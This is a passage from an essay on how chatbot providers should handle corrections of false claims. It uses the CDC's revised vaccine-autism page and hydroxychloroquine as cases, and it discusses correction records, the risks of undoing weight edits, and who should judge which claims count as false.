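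No discovery prompted the change. In *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based*, FactCheck.org calls the new page misleading and points out that numerous rigorous studies have found no link between vaccines and autism. Axios (2025) cites a *Washington Post* report that nobody consulted the agency's career scientists. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, began his own research into autism, but it had not produced evidence of a link as of August 2026, according to Seitz and Armour's *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* (2026).

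Almost every debunked claim would also meet the standard that "studies have not ruled it out." A study can show that any effect is probably smaller than some limit, just as 59 correct answers can show that an error rate is probably below 5%, but it can't show that the effect is exactly zero. By the CDC's new standard, whether hydroxychloroquine helps against COVID-19 would still be an open question.

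On its revised page, the CDC treats MMR differently from the vaccines given to infants. It acknowledges that earlier reviews found, with a high strength of evidence, no association between MMR and autism, though it criticises the underlying studies. In the test that Ross describes, published in October 2026, ChatGPT answered that the best available evidence shows the measles vaccine does not cause autism, and cited the CDC's recommendation of two doses. This is mildly reassuring, but the staff tested one chatbot informally, had no results from before November 2025, and asked about the vaccine for which the CDC concedes the most. A better test would ask about the infant vaccines and compare answers with and without search.

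Chatbots that depend on official sources are more exposed to those sources' errors. KFF, a health policy organisation, found that in 2023 ChatGPT cited agencies such as the CDC and FDA by name only for questions about COVID-19 or vaccines. The White House launched a chatbot, America.gov, on 29 September 2026 and promised answers "only from official government sources". Gounder notes in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* that its health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs. This restriction keeps out propaganda sites but leaves no independent check when an agency is wrong.

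Wrongly calling a claim unsettled can do harm. KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public's Uncertainty on Vaccines* reports that 63% of American adults had heard the claim that MMR vaccines have been proven to cause autism. Fewer than 5% thought it definitely true, and most answered "probably true" or "probably false". A chatbot that calls the claim unsettled could influence many of these people. CIDRAP's *Words matter* describes a *Science* study that found the revised CDC wording could discourage people from vaccinating.

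*Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump's CDC on Vaccine Guidance* (Brown, 2026) reports that many paediatricians said they could no longer direct families to the CDC, and that some now write their own guidance. A model provider shouldn't drop an agency from all topics because of one page, but it should have a person review any reversal before it reaches the model. The reviewer can check what new evidence the agency cites and whether other competent bodies agree.

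### What to record with each correction

Such a review is much easier if the provider has recorded why it made the correction. An entry for hydroxychloroquine on 5 June 2020 might have looked like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Hydroxychloroquine is an effective treatment for COVID-19 |
| Verdict | False for hospital patients, unsettled for people treated at home |
| Source | The RECOVERY investigators' announcement, with the deciding passage |
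| Date of verdict | 5 June 2020 |
| Confidence | High for hospital patients, though the results are preliminary |
| Next review | When the full results appear, or after 30 days |
| Previous verdict | Unsettled |
| Where applied | Database and system prompt |

The correction shouldn't expire automatically on its review date. If it did, a model trained in early 2020 could go back to recommending the drug because nobody had looked at the entry for a month. Automatic expiry is safer for a notice about something with an end date, such as a ballot deadline.

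"Unsettled" is the right verdict when competent researchers have examined the evidence and it doesn't decide the question, or when no adequate study has results yet. This is common, even when there is plenty to read. Niwa and colleagues' annotators had an average of nine pages to consult for each claim, but 29% of the claims were labelled as having too little information. Disagreement alone doesn't justify the verdict, because one agency can dissent without new evidence.

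An answer about an unsettled claim should still be informative. In April 2020, a good answer about hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 would have explained that a small French study had reported less virus in patients who took it, that no large randomised trial had published results, and that the FDA allowed limited hospital use. Patients needed these details, and an answer that said only "experts disagree" would have left them out.

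### Undoing a correction

Removing a correction normally restores the model's earlier answer, which is what the provider wants if the correction was simply a mistake. But if a verdict changes from "false" to "unsettled", the earlier answer may be wrong too, and the provider needs to replace the correction instead of removing it.

| Where the correction is | How to remove it | What else may change |
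|---|---|---|
| Database entry | Delete it and clear any stored copies | Usually nothing |
| System-prompt line | Delete it and release the new prompt | Little, though other answers need a quick check |
| Adapter with one correction | Stop loading it | Any adapter trained on top of it |
| Adapter with many corrections | Retrain it without the withdrawn one | Every other correction in the adapter |
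| Direct weight edit | Subtract the change, or restore an earlier copy | Later edits, especially about the same subject |

Subtracting a weight edit sounds exact, but it can damage later edits. Suppose that the provider adds $\Delta_1$ to the original weights $W_0$ for one correction and then $\Delta_2$ for another. It chooses $\Delta_2$ so that the second fact's key $k_2$ produces the desired value $v_2$:

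$$(W_0 + \Delta_1 + \Delta_2)k_2 = v_2.$$

If it later subtracts $\Delta_1$, the result is

$$(W_0 + \Delta_2)k_2 = v_2 - \Delta_1k_2.$$

The error, $\Delta_1k_2$, is close to zero if the two facts concern unrelated subjects. But if both concern hydroxychloroquine, their keys are nearly the same and the error can be almost as large as the first edit. Withdrawing the COVID-19 correction could then damage a later edit about the drug and malaria. Any fine-tuning after the edit makes subtraction even less reliable, because it changes the surrounding weights.

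A separate adapter is easier to remove, but a provider that trained an adapter on many corrections together can't remove just one correction. A provider could keep recent or disputed corrections in the database and move them into an adapter only after their verdicts have stayed the same for several months.

A correction may also be in more than one place. If the provider began with a prompt notice and later trained the model on the same text, deleting the notice won't undo the training. Customers may have their own copies of the model, and documents written for fine-tuning could end up in the next model's training data. The "where applied" field is meant to help the provider find all these places. The provider should then repeat the whole test, including the neighbouring facts, with the new expected answers.

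### Who should decide what counts as false?

Providers can act fastest, and they can see which questions their users ask. They are also responsible for the product whether or not they decide explicitly. But if providers decided, a few companies would be judging disputed claims for more than a billion people, sometimes including claims about themselves. Facebook consulted outside experts in 2021 and still had to withdraw a verdict within four months.

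Fact-checkers publish their reasons and sources, so others can challenge their verdicts. They are also independent of the government, which let FactCheck.org contradict the CDC. But their coverage is slow and patchy, and some rely on money from the technology companies whose products they check.

Governments hold information that no one else can supply as authoritatively, such as ballot deadlines and drug approvals. They also have an interest in claims about their own performance. KFF's *CDC Vaccine Panel Ends Universal Hepatitis B Recommendation* mentions Senate hearings on alleged government pressure on social media platforms, and the same pressure on a chatbot provider would be harder for the public to see. A provider that relies on web search still has to choose which sources to trust. KFF also mentions a study that found misinformation sites were more open to AI companies' crawlers than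 reputable sites.

European law already imposes some election duties, mostly about process. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to assess and reduce risks to elections. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk. Its rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them. Neither law gives providers a list of false claims to correct, and a general chatbot that gets a ballot deadline wrong probably isn't "intended" to influence anyone's vote. In the United States, election officials wrote to Elon Musk about Grok in 2024, but their letter was a request that X could have refused.

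The most defensible approach is to choose the authority according to the kind of claim. An election office should settle when a deadline falls, because the law gives it that job. The FDA decides whether a drug is authorised, but whether the drug works is a scientific question on which the agency can be wrong or out of date. For scientific claims, a provider should look for agreement among bodies that don't answer to the same minister. It should also publish its list of corrections, with sources and dates, and give people a way to contest an entry. A public list would attract lobbying and show propagandists which claims the provider had missed, but without one, outsiders could find a mistaken correction only by happening to ask the model the right question.
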